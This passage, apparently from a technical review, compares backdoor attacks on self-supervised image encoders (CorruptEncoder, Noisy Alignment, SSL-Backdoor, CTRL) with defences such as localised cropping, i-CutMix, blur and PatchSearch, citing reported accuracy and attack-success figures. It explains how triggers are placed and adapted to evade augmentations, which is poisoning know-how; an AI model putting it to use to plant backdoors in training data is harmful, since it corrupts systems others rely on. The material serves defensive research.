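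When two views overlap this much, an encoder can match them using a patch of fur or a piece of fence that appears in both. Cropping is useful because it trains the encoder to relate separate parts of an animal, and heavily overlapping views provide little of that training.

Chen, Gui and colleagues, in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, a 2025 paper on a later attack, use the same idea from the attacker's side. They build on earlier work according to which two views should ideally share only the information that the later task needs. Anything else the views share can become a shortcut, a way to match them without learning what the task requires. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues sort the pairs of views from a poisoned picture into three cases:

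- Neither view shows the trigger or the target class, so the pair does nothing for the attack.
- One view shows only the trigger and the other only the target class. This is the best case for the attacker, because the encoder has nothing else to match.
- Both views show some of each. The encoder can then match them by whatever they have in common, and may never link the trigger to the target class.

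Localised cropping makes the last case much more common, but it creates the same kind of shortcut in clean pictures. The overlap that keeps the encoder from linking a trigger to a dog also makes the encoder less likely to link one part of a dog to another. This suggests that the trade-off comes from the method and that a better choice of δ will not remove it.

The loss would be greater if cropping were the only alteration. Zhang and colleagues also tried the opposite change, keeping only ordinary random cropping. With clean training data, accuracy fell to 44.2%, while CorruptEncoder still succeeded in 69.3% of cases. They attribute the modest drop in the attack's success to a weaker classifier that misclassifies the reference objects. Recolouring and blurring thus matter much more for accuracy than for this attack, and localised cropping keeps both. It also doesn't change the size of the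 first view, so the encoder still sees objects at many scales.

How much localised cropping harms the encoder may also depend on the pictures. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so two distant crops often show different parts of the same thing. In a street scene, distant crops may show a bus and a tree, which is a less obviously useful pair. Localised cropping might therefore do less harm on such pictures. Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on everyday scenes but reported no results for the defence on them.

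### ContrastiveCrop limits the place but not the distance

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2022) designed ContrastiveCrop to improve accuracy (*Crafting Better Contrastive Views for Siamese Representation Learning*). They argue that purely random crops can produce worse views because they ignore the content of the picture. ContrastiveCrop therefore takes both views from a box around the main object.

On poisoned data it gave 62.1% accuracy, slightly more than the 61.2% of the undefended encoder. But it stopped neither CorruptEncoder nor CorruptEncoder+, which succeeded in 98.5% of cases, because the box contains both the object and the trigger.

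ContrastiveCrop and localised cropping both confine the views to part of the picture. ContrastiveCrop places both views inside a box that depends on what the picture shows, but they can still be far apart. In localised cropping, the first view can lie anywhere and the second has to be near it. The comparison suggests that the attack depends on the distance between the views. Localised cropping lost 4.6 points of accuracy on clean data and ContrastiveCrop gained only half a point, so combining them would probably not make up the loss.

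### Noisy Alignment and cropping defences against it

Noisy Alignment, the attack of Chen and colleagues, is a good test of localised cropping because it exploits the same weakness as CorruptEncoder. Each poisoned image is two square pictures of equal size joined without a gap. One shows the target class, and the other is an ordinary picture with the trigger in its centre. As with CorruptEncoder, the attacker hopes that one crop falls inside each half.

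The ordinary picture around the trigger serves a purpose. Let $u$ be the feature vector of a picture of the target class, scaled to length 1, and let $v$ be the vector of a picture of a panda with the trigger on it. One can split $v$ into a part that points along $u$, with length $\alpha$, and a remainder $r$ at right angles to $u$. The similarity of the two vectors is then

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \lVert r \rVert^2}}$$

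The similarity rises when $\alpha$ grows or when $r$ shrinks. The remainder $r$ contains what the encoder still recognises of the panda. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier attacks work only on $\alpha$. Their own attack places the trigger on many ordinary pictures and pairs them with the target class, which also teaches the encoder to ignore the rest of a picture that contains the trigger.

For localised cropping this makes little difference. In a joined image of 400 by 200 pixels with a 40-pixel trigger, the probability of a harmful pair is the same as in the CorruptEncoder example, and a small δ should make it zero. Chen and colleagues did not run this test. They tried two simpler changes to cropping, which they call adaptive defences because the design takes the attack's mechanism into account. One raises the minimum size of a crop from 20% of the picture to 80%, and the other removes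 random cropping altogether. The results, in per cent, are:

| Cropping | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.1 | 82.3 |
| Crops of at least 80% | 42.9 | 0.5 |
| None | 36.1 | 0.9 |

Large crops work as a defence because a crop that covers 80% of the joined image has to include a good part of both halves, so both views show the target class and the trigger. Their success supports the explanation that the attack depends on crops that separate the two.

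In Chen and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell by 23.2 points with the large crops and by 30.0 with no cropping. Localised cropping reduced Zhang and colleagues' accuracy by about 5 points. The comparison is loose, because Chen and colleagues trained for 300 epochs instead of 200 and used a different classification task. But both groups used 100 ImageNet classes, and Chen and colleagues' default set-up was also a ResNet-18 with MoCo v2. The differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

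Overlap alone does not explain it either, because two crops that each cover 80% of a picture share at least three quarters of their area, slightly less than the 81% minimum for equal views at δ = 0.2. A more likely reason is that large crops always show nearly the whole picture, so the encoder can rely on the overall layout, much as it can without cropping. Localised cropping still produces small views from all over the picture, with a different pair in each epoch. If so, this is a good reason to prefer localised cropping to larger crops, at least against attacks of this type.

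### Other defences against Noisy Alignment

Chen and colleagues also tried several detectors, most of which did well only on small images. On CIFAR-10, Beatrix had a recall of 96% and a precision of 95%, and DECREE had 92% and 89%. On ImageNet-100, DECREE still had a recall of 99%, but its precision fell to 50%, while DeDe had a recall of 49% and a precision of 57%. SSL-Cleanse missed the attack even on CIFAR-10.

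DECREE did poorly on ImageNet-100 despite its recall of 99%. Its precision was 50%, and a detector would get the same figures by flagging nearly everything in a test set that is half poisoned. Chen and colleagues got these figures even with the best threshold for DECREE, chosen after the fact, which a real defender could not do. They also report an AUC of 0.31, where AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random poisoned item a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing would give 0.5.

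They conclude that attacks on larger images are harder to detect. This may be true, but the amount of poison also differed. They added about 650 poisoned images to ImageNet-100 and about 2,500 to CIFAR-10. Although they give the poisoning ratio as 0.5% for both, 2,500 images is 5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000. The poison was therefore about ten times as concentrated in CIFAR-10, where detection worked, and this alone could explain some of the difference.

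In their appendix, Chen and colleagues also report results for PatchSearch, which looks for poisoned images in the training data. On ImageNet-100 with MoCo v2, it removed 38,710 images, close to a third of the dataset. Only about 300 of these were poisoned, less than half of the poisoned images in the dataset. After the encoder was retrained on the remaining images, the attack still succeeded in 61.0% of cases. With SimSiam, PatchSearch removed 28,666 images and the attack succeeded in 77.1% of cases.

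SCAN identified the poisoned class on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet-100. Activation Clustering failed on CIFAR-10. Distillation, which trains a new encoder from the poisoned one with clean images, reduced the attack success rate to below 1% but lowered accuracy considerably. Of these defences, only distillation and the two changes to cropping stopped the attack on ImageNet-100, and all three made the encoder clearly worse.

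### Triggers that appear in both views

Localised cropping works by preventing views from separating the trigger and the object. Some attacks do not need that separation, and there is good reason to doubt that the defence would stop them. The discussion of these attacks below is inference, because Zhang and colleagues tested localised cropping only against the two versions of CorruptEncoder.

In SSL-Backdoor, Saha and colleagues paste the trigger at a random place on photographs of the target class, so it often lies on the animal. Two nearby views of such a picture will usually both show part of the animal, and they will both show the trigger more often than two ordinary crops do. For the 40-pixel trigger and 100-pixel crops in the earlier example, two independent crops both contain the whole trigger with probability 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.014. Localised cropping with δ = 0.2 and views of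 equal size raises this probability to about 0.10, seven times as high.

Localised cropping might strengthen SSL-Backdoor, which could be a serious drawback. Saha and colleagues found that this attack almost stopped working when only one of the two views could contain the trigger, and localised cropping makes it more likely that both do. Zhang and colleagues measured success rates of 18.3% or less for the attack, but Chen and colleagues later measured 50.9% with MoCo v2 and 70.2% with BYOL. A defender who chose localised cropping because of the CorruptEncoder results would not know how it affects SSL-Backdoor.

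CTRL's trigger covers the whole image, so taking the two views from nearby regions neither removes the trigger nor separates it from the object. Localised cropping may change how strongly the encoder learns to associate the trigger with the object, but there is no obvious reason it would prevent the association.

One version of CorruptEncoder falls between these cases. To evade PatchSearch, Zhang and colleagues replaced the small patch with a large, faint pattern beside the reference object, and the attack still succeeded in 71.7% of cases. A similar trigger gave Noisy Alignment a success rate of 88.2%. If the pattern begins at the edge of the object, there is no gap between them for localised cropping to exploit. Many nearby views would include both the object and part of the pattern, much as in SSL-Backdoor. Whether a strip of the pattern is enough to create the backdoor is an open question.

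Localised cropping does not block the main route of attack on encoders trained on pairs of images and captions, because the poisoned caption links the trigger to the target even if training never compares two crops of the same image.

### How much evidence there is

All the measurements of localised cropping come from one set-up, which used a single pre-training dataset, a ResNet-18 encoder, MoCo v2 and African hunting dogs as the target class. Zhang and colleagues varied the training method, the encoder and the pre-training data when they tested their attack, but not when they tested the defence. Making positive pairs easier could reduce accuracy by a different amount in BYOL and SimSiam than in MoCo v2, because BYOL and SimSiam train only on positive pairs.

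Later results also raise questions about how often the attack succeeds without the defence. When Chen and colleagues ran CorruptEncoder+ on ImageNet-100, it succeeded in 55.1% of cases with MoCo v2, 42.1% with SimCLR, 26.1% with SimSiam and 20.4% with BYOL. Zhang and colleagues had reported 97.8% with MoCo v2. Training length may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues found that CorruptEncoder's success rate with MoCo v2 and BYOL reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs, then often declined. They suspect that later training spreads the feature vectors more evenly and so weakens the link between the trigger and the reference object. The drop to 0.9% under localised cropping is far too large for this to explain, since Zhang and colleagues trained the defended and undefended encoders in the same way. But with longer training or another method, the defence might reduce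 accuracy by the same amount while protecting against a much weaker attack.

No independent re-test of localised cropping seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Chen and colleagues used CorruptEncoder+ as a rival attack but tested changes to cropping other than localised cropping. Dai and colleagues re-examined six attacks in 2026, aiming to turn them into watermarks that show who owns a dataset. They rate CorruptEncoder as highly sensitive to the downstream task, which is another reason to want results from more than one task.

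In the most recent work on a related attack, *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) attack networks that sort unlabelled images into groups. They cite both CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment, but their trigger works by surviving in both views of a picture, so localised cropping would do little to stop it. They instead propose distillation with a small set of clean images, and report that it recovers much of the network's ability to sort images but does not fully remove the trigger's effect.

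## Mixing and blurring training images: i-CutMix and related augmentations

Unlike localised cropping, which changes where the two views of a picture come from, mixing and blurring change what the views contain. This makes the trigger a less reliable cue for matching them. Developers already use both techniques to make networks more accurate, so a defender may lose nothing by adding them.

### Pasting part of one image into another

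CutMix, the kind of mixing that matters most here, comes from supervised learning. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, give a procedure that works as follows for a picture of a dog and a picture of a car:

1. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
2. Centre a box on a random point of the dog picture. Its sides are √(1−λ) times as long as the picture's, so its area is 1−λ of the picture.
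3. Fill the box with the pixels from the same place in the car picture.
4. Train the network to answer "dog" with weight λ and "car" with weight 1−λ.

If λ is 0.7, the box is about 55% as wide and as high as the picture, and the target label is 30% "car".

Borgnia and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a 4 × 4-pixel trigger patch. When every training image of the target class had the patch, CutMix lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 36% and raised clean accuracy from 85% to 94%. When only a tenth of those images had it, the success rate fell from 57% to 23% and accuracy rose from 94% to 95%. Most of the nine-point accuracy gain in the first test therefore came from undoing damage caused by the poisoning, since without CutMix the network had learned to recognise the target class by its patch and did badly when the patch was missing. *DP-InstaHide* (2021) reports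 a larger effect in its most aggressive supervised test, where CutMix reduced the success rate from 98.3% to 14.1%.

Mixup, an older method, averages two whole pictures instead of pasting a box from one into the other, so the patch stays in the picture but is fainter. When Borgnia and colleagues tested mixup, it left the attack's success rate at 100% in the harsher case and lowered it from 57% to 42% in the milder one.

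### Matching a mixed image without labels

Contrastive training has no labels to mix, so *i-Mix* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) treats each image in a training batch as its own class. i-CutMix, the version of this method that pastes boxes, takes one view of image A, pastes in a box from a view of image B, and trains the encoder to match the result to both sources. The other view of A counts as the correct match with weight λ, and the other view of B with weight 1−λ.

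Let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the cosine similarities between the mixed view and the unmixed views of A and B. Let $Z$ be the sum of $e^{c/\tau}$ over all candidates, where $\tau$ is the temperature. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = -\lambda \ln \frac{e^{c_A/\tau}}{Z} - (1-\lambda) \ln \frac{e^{c_B/\tau}}{Z}$$

This is the ordinary InfoNCE loss for A and for B, weighted by area. With a 70/30 mix, a temperature of 0.2 and only these two candidates, an encoder that ignores the pasted piece might give similarities of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, for a loss of 1.22. Equal similarities would give 0.69. The lowest possible loss is 0.61, which the encoder reaches when $c_A$ exceeds $c_B$ by about 0.17. To reach it, the encoder has to represent both images and how much of each is present.

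MoCo needs a small change, because it normally compares a view only with its own partner and the vectors in the queue. Lee and colleagues add the partners of the other images in the batch to the candidates, which then include B's partner. They also adapt the method to BYOL. However, they use mixup by default, so a developer who adopts the method to improve accuracy may get little protection against patches if the results from supervised learning also apply here.

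### Why the patch becomes a worse cue

In SSL-Backdoor, the encoder can match two views of a poisoned photograph by the patch alone. i-CutMix interferes with this by pasting a box from one picture into another. Sometimes the box covers the patch, so the encoder has to use the rest of the picture. At other times the box carries the patch into another picture, usually of a different class, and matching by the patch is then only partly right.

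A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Take a very small patch in the middle of a poisoned view. The box covers the middle of a picture with probability 1−λ. If the poisoned view is the base picture, the patch therefore stays visible with probability λ, and the poisoned image has weight λ in the loss. Averaged over all the cases in which the patch is visible, that weight is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \lambda \cdot \lambda \, d\lambda}{\int_0^1 \lambda \, d\lambda} = \frac{1/3}{1/2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

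By symmetry, the result is the same when the poisoned view supplies the box. Mixing reduces the average weight with which a visible patch identifies the right partner from one to two thirds. The patch is still a useful cue, so one would expect i-CutMix to weaken a backdoor without removing it.

### Results on ImageNet-100

Tejankar and colleagues found this when they pre-trained encoders on the roughly 127,000 training images of ImageNet-100 and used SSL-Backdoor with ten pairs of target class and trigger. Each trigger measured 50 × 50 pixels, about 5% of the picture, and was placed randomly away from the edges. The trigger appeared in half of the target class's images at a poisoning ratio of 0.5% and in all of them at 1%.

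The encoders were ResNet-18s trained with MoCo v2 or BYOL, and a ViT-B trained with MoCo-v3, a later version of MoCo. ViT-B is a vision transformer, a much larger network that processes a picture as a sequence of small tiles. The linear probes used 1% of the labels. In the table, each arrow points from the result without i-CutMix to the result with it. Both are percentages averaged over the ten targets.

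| Encoder and poisoning ratio | Accuracy, clean training data | Accuracy, poisoned training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, MoCo-v3, 0.5% | 70.5 → 75.6 | 70.6 → 75.6 | 34.5 → 4.9 |
| ViT-B, MoCo-v3, 1% | 70.5 → 75.6 | 70.7 → 75.5 | 51.2 → 8.8 |
| ResNet-18, MoCo v2, 0.5% | 49.7 → 55.9 | 50.0 → 55.4 | 14.2 → 2.5 |
| ResNet-18, BYOL, 0.5% | 65.7 → 65.8 | 66.5 → 67.0 | 42.0 → 7.4 |

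i-CutMix reduced the attack success rate to between a sixth and a seventh of its former value, and accuracy rose in every row. Encoders trained with i-CutMix on clean data put only 0.3% to 0.5% of the triggered images in the target class, so the remaining 2.5% to 8.8% is mostly a real backdoor. When Tejankar and colleagues also removed suspicious training images with their own method, PatchSearch, the rate fell to between 0.4% and 0.8%.

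The effect varies widely between targets, which the averages don't show. With BYOL, the attack success rate fell from 55.0% to 18.8% for a gas mask and from 68.5% to 5.8% for a goose, but stayed at 7.2% for a laptop. With MoCo v2, the success rate for the laptop fell from 9.4% to 1.9%, so the BYOL exception may be due to chance in one training run. A defender cannot know in advance which kind of target an attacker has chosen.

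*Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) retested i-CutMix at both poisoning ratios. It also found low attack success rates, and higher accuracy than with PatchSearch alone.

### Covering the patch is not enough

Tejankar and colleagues tested which part of i-CutMix makes it effective. They used the ViT-B encoder, a 0.5% poison rate and Rottweiler as the target class. In one variant, they kept the pasting but dropped the weights from the loss, so only the base image counted as the right match. In two others, they pasted a black box or a box of random noise instead of a piece of another image.

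| Variant | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No i-CutMix | 70.5 | 28.5 |
| i-CutMix | 75.6 | 5.4 |
| Pasted image, unweighted loss | 71.4 | 2.1 |
| Black box | 71.5 | 26.9 |
| Random noise | 70.5 | 29.9 |

A black box hides the trigger just as a piece of another picture does, yet it hardly weakened the attack, so the protection must come mainly from mixing in real image content. The calculation above supports this. With a black box, the patch still leads to the right partner whenever it is visible. With pasting and the unweighted loss, it leads to the right partner when it is in the base picture and to the wrong one when it was pasted in with the box, which gives an average weight of one half. This is below the two thirds for full i-CutMix, and the attack success rate was also lower. But the gap between 5.4% and 2.1% comes from a single target and could be chance.

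Tejankar and colleagues' broader explanation is that pasting makes the encoder use the whole image rather than small regions. To check this, they took influential patches from unpoisoned images, pasted them on other images and counted how many of those images the encoder then grouped with the patch's source. i-CutMix lowered the total count by 71.3% for the BYOL encoder and by 45.4% for ViT-B. This fits their explanation and means that the defence does not depend on anything peculiar to triggers.

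Blacking out part of each training image has worked better for erasing backdoors from supervised networks. In *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), blacking out one 3 × 3 square per image lowered the success rate of BadNets, a simple patch attack, from 100% to 28.2%, and accuracy from 85.7% to 82.7%. The success rate of another attack, Trojan, fell only to 50.2%. The paper concludes that such alterations help only when they resemble the trigger.

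### Why accuracy can rise

i-CutMix makes the views harder to match, whereas localised cropping makes them easier. The encoder has to recognise an object from the part that remains, next to a piece of an unrelated image. It also trains on new combinations of images in every epoch. In the Rottweiler test, most of the accuracy gain depended on the weighted loss. Pasting without it gave the best protection, but accuracy was 71.4% instead of 75.6%.

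i-CutMix also helps when something covers part of a test image. Pasting the trigger on test images cost a clean ViT-B encoder 5.9 points of accuracy, but only 1.2 points if it had trained with i-CutMix.

The gain may be smaller for other developers. Lee and colleagues found that mixing helps most when there is little training data or when the other alterations are weak, and 127,000 images is a small training set by web-scale standards. BYOL gained only 0.1 points on clean data. A developer who mixes images to improve accuracy already has the protection against backdoors that mixing provides.

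### What blurring does to CTRL

CTRL's faint pattern covers the whole image, so a pasted box cannot hide all of it. When a box covers 30% of a poisoned image, the pattern still fills the other 70% of the view and the poisoned image has 70% of the weight, so the pattern remains an accurate cue. i-CutMix should therefore work less well against CTRL than against a patch, although Tejankar and colleagues did not test this.

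Li and colleagues put the trigger in an image's colour, because people notice small changes in colour less than small changes in brightness. They separate the colour from the brightness, describe each of the two colour channels as a sum of waves, strengthen the waves with frequencies 15 and 31, and convert the result back into a picture. If the conversion covers the whole image, these waves repeat about every four and every two pixels on a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide.

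Gaussian blur, a common alteration in contrastive training, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. A blur of width σ multiplies the strength of a wave that repeats every $p$ pixels by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/p^2}$$

A blur width of one pixel leaves about 1% of the finer wave and about a third of the coarser one. A wave that spans the whole picture keeps 98% of its strength, so the outlines of large objects survive. Cropping and enlarging part of the picture before blurring makes the waves longer, so the blur removes less of them.

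In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen and colleagues trained encoders with and without blur on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with CTRL. Each arrow again goes from the result without blur to the result with it, in per cent.

| Training method | Accuracy, poisoned training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 79.0 → 82.3 | 40.1 → 11.2 |
| BYOL | 82.3 → 84.1 | 67.9 → 13.4 |
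| SimSiam | 70.4 → 72.9 | 68.5 → 13.4 |
| SimCLR | 69.1 → 72.4 | 81.1 → 22.0 |

Blur reduced the attack's success rate to near the chance level of 10% with three of the four methods, but the attack still partly worked with SimCLR. Accuracy rose by 1.8 to 3.3 points. On ImageNet-100, CTRL succeeded in at most 4.7% of cases with blur, but there was no matching run without blur, so it is unclear how much blur contributed to the low success rate.

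Li and colleagues describe their CTRL trigger as resistant to augmentation, but they trained with only cropping, mirroring, colour changes and conversion to grey. Leaving out blur probably explains part of the wide spread in published results for CTRL. Conversion to grey also removes nearly all of the trigger, because the pattern is in the colour channels. Li and colleagues applied it to 20% of the views, so both views kept their colour in only 64% of pairs, yet CTRL still reached a success rate of 85.3% with SimCLR on CIFAR-10. Destroying the trigger in a minority of views may therefore not be enough to stop the attack.

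### Noise, frequency filters and the triggers that survive

Li and colleagues tried random noise as a defence against CTRL. The attack's success rate stayed high at noise levels up to 16 on the 255-step brightness scale. At 25, the success rate fell to 16%, and accuracy fell by 2.1 points. Defenders do not know how strong the trigger is, so they cannot tell how much noise to add. Blur looks like the better choice against this trigger, since it removes the fine waves and raised accuracy in tests by Chen and colleagues.

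An attacker can adapt to blur by using lower-frequency triggers. Li and colleagues note that lower frequencies and stronger patterns make CTRL more effective but easier to see. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) describes how to make triggers that leave no visible trace in the high frequencies, and blur would presumably leave most of such a trigger in place. Blur does not stop patch triggers either. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, SSL-Backdoor succeeded in 40% to 69% of cases with blur switched on.

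Other defences target frequency triggers directly, but for different kinds of training. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) proposes two that alter the frequencies of the input. The paper's attack selects frequencies based on how sensitive the network is to them, so filtering them out might also remove information the network needs. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (2024) presents UPure, a defence for training in which only some images have labels. UPure reduced the success rate of CTRL's trigger to 0%, with slight changes in accuracy. Neither result shows how a contrastive encoder would perform with these defences.

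Standard augmentations already give contrastive encoders some protection against invisible triggers. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) found that several invisible triggers from supervised learning work poorly on contrastive encoders, even when the attacker controls the training. It attributes this to the triggers changing an image in much the same way as the augmentations do. An encoder that has learned to ignore the augmentations will tend to ignore the triggers too.

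BLTO's tuned trigger avoids this problem, succeeding in about 99% of cases on CIFAR-10 with all four training methods in the same experiments in which blur nearly disabled CTRL. But Chen and colleagues found that the trigger resembles the target class so strongly that it also fools encoders trained on clean data in 80% to 90% of cases. After they corrected for this, poisoning accounted for only 9 to 18 percentage points of the attack's success rate. Altering the training images to break a planted association could therefore remove at most those points.

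## PatchSearch: finding the trigger patch and removing poisoned images

i-CutMix weakens a backdoor but leaves the poisoned images in the training set. PatchSearch, a defence that Tejankar and colleagues designed for small visible triggers, tries to find those images and delete them. It needs no labels and no trusted data. The defender trains an encoder on the suspect images, uses it to search for poison, and then trains a second encoder on the images that remain. In their main tests, the attack success rate fell to between 0.7% and 1.5%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points. The main cost is the extra training run.

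### How the search works

A trigger patch covers only about 5% of an image but strongly influences the encoder's output. PatchSearch therefore looks for small pieces of images that, when pasted onto other images, change how the encoder groups them.

1. Train a first encoder on all the images, including any poisoned ones.
2. Sort the images into 1,000 clusters with k-means, which assigns each feature vector to the nearest cluster centre.
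3. Take one image and find the 60 × 60-pixel window that did most to put it in its cluster.
4. Paste this window onto 1,000 test images and count how many move to the cluster the window came from. The count is the image's poison score.
5. Score several thousand images in this way, concentrating on the clusters with the highest scores.
6. Train a small network to recognise the windows from the 20 highest-scoring images, and delete every training image that it flags.
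7. Train the final encoder on the remaining images.

The third step uses Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the image regions that most affect a classifier's score for one class. An encoder trained without labels has no classes, so Tejankar and colleagues treat each cluster as a class and score an image by the cosine similarity between its feature vector and the cluster's centre. Saha and colleagues had found that poisoned images lie close together in feature space. If the trigger causes this, it should stand out on the heat map.

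The test images in the fourth step, which need not be clean, are those closest to their cluster centres and so the hardest to move to another cluster. Even so, a high score does not prove that a window contains a trigger. A piece of an ordinary picture of a chime scored 690 with an encoder trained on clean data.

Scoring all 127,000 images would take about 127 million passes through the encoder. The search instead scores two random images from each cluster, gives the cluster the higher of the two scores, drops the lowest-scoring quarter of the clusters, and repeats until none are left. The number of images it scores is about

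$$2 \times 1000 \times (1 + 0.75 + 0.75^2 + \cdots) = 8000$$

or 6% of the training set. This shortcut works if the poisoned images are concentrated in a few clusters. With 1,000 clusters, each contains 127 images on average, so 650 poisoned images can make up most of several clusters, and two random draws from one of those will probably include a poisoned image. Larger clusters would mix them with more clean images. In Tejankar and colleagues' test with 100 clusters and two draws per round, the 20 highest-scoring images included no poisoned ones, although that search also scored far fewer images.

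Deleting the images with the highest scores works less well. When Tejankar and colleagues scored every image, finding most of the poison sometimes meant flagging many clean images too. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM picks the wrong window in some poisoned images, which then get low scores. The network in the sixth step avoids this problem because it detects the patch directly. It is trained on ordinary training images, some with one of the 20 windows pasted on at a random place and size, and some without. Some of the examples treated as clean are poisoned, so Tejankar and colleagues leave out the most suspicious images, stop training early and average the predictions of five networks.

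### What the search finds

PatchSearch was tested on a ResNet-18 trained with BYOL at a poisoning ratio of 0.5%. Of the 20 highest-scoring images, 99.5% were poisoned. The small network then found 98.0% of all poisoned images, with a precision of 58.8%. It flagged about 1,115 of the 127,000 training images. The attacker had supplied about 650 poisoned images, so PatchSearch removed about 637 of them, missed 13 and deleted nearly 480 clean images.

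The results for ViT-B, the larger network, were similar. At a poisoning ratio of 0.5%, recall was 98.8% and precision was 48.3%. At 1%, recall was 99.0% and precision was 59.5%.

In the BYOL test, four out of ten images that PatchSearch deleted were clean, but these 480 images made up less than 0.4% of the training set. In another test, PatchSearch deleted about 6,000 clean images and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. In a later re-run by other researchers, it deleted about 12,000 and accuracy fell by 2.4 points. Both losses are roughly 0.2 points per thousand clean images, so deleting 480 should lower accuracy by roughly 0.1 points. Accuracy with BYOL did fall by 0.1 points, although a difference that small could be chance.

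Deleting the poisoned images also removes useful training data, because in SSL-Backdoor they are real photographs of the target class with a patch pasted on. At a poisoning ratio of 0.5%, PatchSearch removes about half of that class's pictures, and at 1% nearly all of them. The final encoder then has few examples to learn the class from. At 1%, the classifier built on ViT-B wrongly put 43 test images without the trigger in the target class, compared with 15 before the defence. Clean accuracy hardly reflects this loss because it averages over 100 classes.

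### The encoder after cleaning

In Tejankar and colleagues' headline result, PatchSearch raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 38.2% to 63.7%, close to the 64.6% of an encoder trained on clean data. These figures appear to come from ViT-B at a poisoning ratio of 1%, although their detailed results for that setting give 37.7% without a defence and 64.7% for the clean encoder.

The table shows attack success rate and clean accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten target classes. All the encoders started from poisoned data.

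| Encoder and poisoning ratio | Success: no defence | Success: PatchSearch | Success: with i-CutMix too | Accuracy: no defence | Accuracy: PatchSearch | Accuracy: with i-CutMix too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, MoCo-v3, 0.5% | 34.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 70.6 | 70.2 | 75.2 |
| ViT-B, MoCo-v3, 1% | 51.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 70.7 | 70.1 | 75.0 |
| ResNet-18, MoCo v2, 0.5% | 14.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 50.0 | 49.7 | 55.3 |
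| ResNet-18, BYOL, 0.5% | 42.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 66.5 | 66.4 | 66.8 |

PatchSearch alone gave lower attack success rates than i-CutMix alone, which left 2.5% to 8.8%. Much of what remains after PatchSearch is ordinary classification error. For ViT-B with 0.5% poisoning, the highest remaining rate was 2.6%, with vacuum cleaner as the target class, but an encoder trained on clean data made the same mistake 2.3% of the time. The 1.9% rate for laptop looks more like a remnant of the backdoor, because the clean encoder's rate was only 0.8%.

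Using PatchSearch and i-CutMix together gave the best protection in every row. PatchSearch removes most of the poisoned images, and i-CutMix weakens the effect of the rest. i-CutMix also raised accuracy by more than PatchSearch lowered it. Adding PatchSearch to i-CutMix lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.5 points.

A defender should train the first encoder without i-CutMix, because the search depends on a strong backdoor. i-CutMix should be used only when training the final encoder.

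In a test with MoCo v2 at a poisoning ratio of 1%, PatchSearch also gave higher accuracy than distillation, a defence that needs trusted data. Accuracy was 49.4% with PatchSearch and 44.6% with distillation using a quarter of the dataset as trusted data.

### The cost of searching

A defender doesn't know whether the data is poisoned, so PatchSearch's effect on clean data matters too. Applied to clean data, it deleted about 6,000 images, or 5% of the training set, and lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 70.5% to 69.2%, a larger drop than on poisoned data. With no trigger to find, the 20 highest-scoring windows probably show ordinary but influential things, and the small network then flags many images that contain something similar.

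A person could avoid much of this loss by looking at the 20 windows before deleting any images. If the same odd patch appears in most of them, there has probably been an attack. Tejankar and colleagues mention that finding the poisoned images can help trace their source, which i-CutMix cannot do.

PatchSearch roughly doubles the computing time. In the paper's set-up, pre-training ViT-B took about 16 hours and the search took another 1.5 hours. A second pre-training run brings the total to about 33.5 hours.

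The first encoder may not need full training. In tests with BYOL, the attack on the Rottweiler class succeeded 64% of the time after 60 epochs and 39% after 200. For the ambulance class, the rate was 6% after 60 epochs, 21% after 100 and 18% after 200. Stopping the first run after 100 epochs would have kept a strong backdoor in both cases and saved a quarter of the total pre-training. However, these tests measured the attack, not the search, and a defender cannot see how strong an unknown backdoor is. The Rottweiler backdoor was also stronger after 60 epochs than at the end, which supports the earlier doubts about early stopping as a defence.

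The choice of first encoder matters more. When Tejankar and colleagues searched with a ResNet-18 trained with MoCo v2, only 52.5% of the top 20 images were poisoned. They therefore used data already filtered with ViT-B for the MoCo v2 results in the table. A developer who wants a small MoCo v2 encoder may have to train a much larger network first, but can then train any number of encoders on the filtered data.

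Tejankar and colleagues say the attack was too weak for PatchSearch to detect with MoCo v2, but this can't be the whole explanation. With BYOL, the attack on the laptop class succeeded in only 7.2% of cases, less than MoCo v2's average of 14.2%, yet almost all the images the search found across all ten targets were poisoned. PatchSearch may depend more on whether the encoder groups the poisoned images together than on how often the attack succeeds.

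Changing the training method might avoid the second training run. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture instead of matching views, and earlier work had found it fairly resistant to these attacks. Tejankar and colleagues compared an undefended MAE with a MoCo-v3 encoder protected by both PatchSearch and i-CutMix, fine-tuning all the weights of both on labelled images. With 1% of the labels, the MAE reached 65.7% accuracy and the contrastive encoder 78.2%. With 10%, they reached 84.0% and 84.9%. For a developer with plenty of labels, switching methods may be less work than defending a contrastive encoder.

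### Larger triggers and other datasets

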